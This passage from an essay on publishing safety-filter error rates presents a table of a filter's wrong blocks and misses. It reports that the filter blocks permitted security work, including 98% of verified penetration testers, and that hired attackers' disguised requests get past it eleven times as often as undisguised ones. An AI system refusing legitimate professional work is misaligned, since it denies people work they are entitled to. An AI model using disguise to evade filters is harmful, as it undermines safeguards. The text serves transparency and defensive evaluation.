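| Judges | Two outside experts, using the published policy | The same experts |
| Sample | 20,000 permitted requests, drawn at random from one month's traffic | 400 attempts by 20 hired attackers |
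| Overall | 60, or 0.3% (0.23% to 0.39%) | 24, or 6% (4% to 9%) |
| Worst-affected category | Security work: 45 of 500, or 9% (7% to 12%) | Disguised requests: 22 of 200, or 11% (7% to 16%) |
| Everything else | 15 of 19,500, or 0.08% (0.05% to 0.13%) | Undisguised requests: 2 of 200, or 1% (0.3% to 4%) |
| Larger unit | 44 of 2,000 sessions interrupted, or 2.2% (1.6% to 2.9%) | 3 of 20 attackers completed a whole task, or 15% (5% to 36%) |
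| Previous version, same samples and policy | 150, or 0.75% | 22, or 5.5% |
| Legitimate work blocked on purpose | 196 of 200 penetration-testing requests from verified professionals, or 98% (95% to 99%) | No counterpart |

With this table, the company could fairly claim 60% fewer false positives, since they fell from 150 to 60 on the same requests under the same policy. Readers could also see that misses rose from 22 to 24, though that difference may easily be due to chance. They would see the 9% rate for security work, which they couldn't learn from the overall rate of 0.3%, and the last row covers the professionals whom a count of false positives leaves out. The company would also need to give the date and the filter's version, because a later update could make the figures obsolete.

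The column on wrong blocks gives attackers very little help, though a company may object that such detail would aid them. Knowing that a filter blocks 9% of permitted security work doesn't reveal which wording gets past it, and attackers can already learn something about a visible filter by sending it requests. Anthropic has published long lists of what Fable 5's cybersecurity filter should block and allow, along with a draft scale for rating jailbreaks.

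The column on misses is more sensitive. An attacker who reads that disguised requests succeed 11 times as often as undisguised ones learns where to start, and a breakdown by type of disguise would help them even more. A company could keep the published categories broad, fix serious gaps before reporting them, and show the successful prompts only to auditors who agree to keep them secret. Sharma and colleagues similarly withheld some details of their method to protect the system, but still published how often the filter refused ordinary traffic and how often attacks succeeded.
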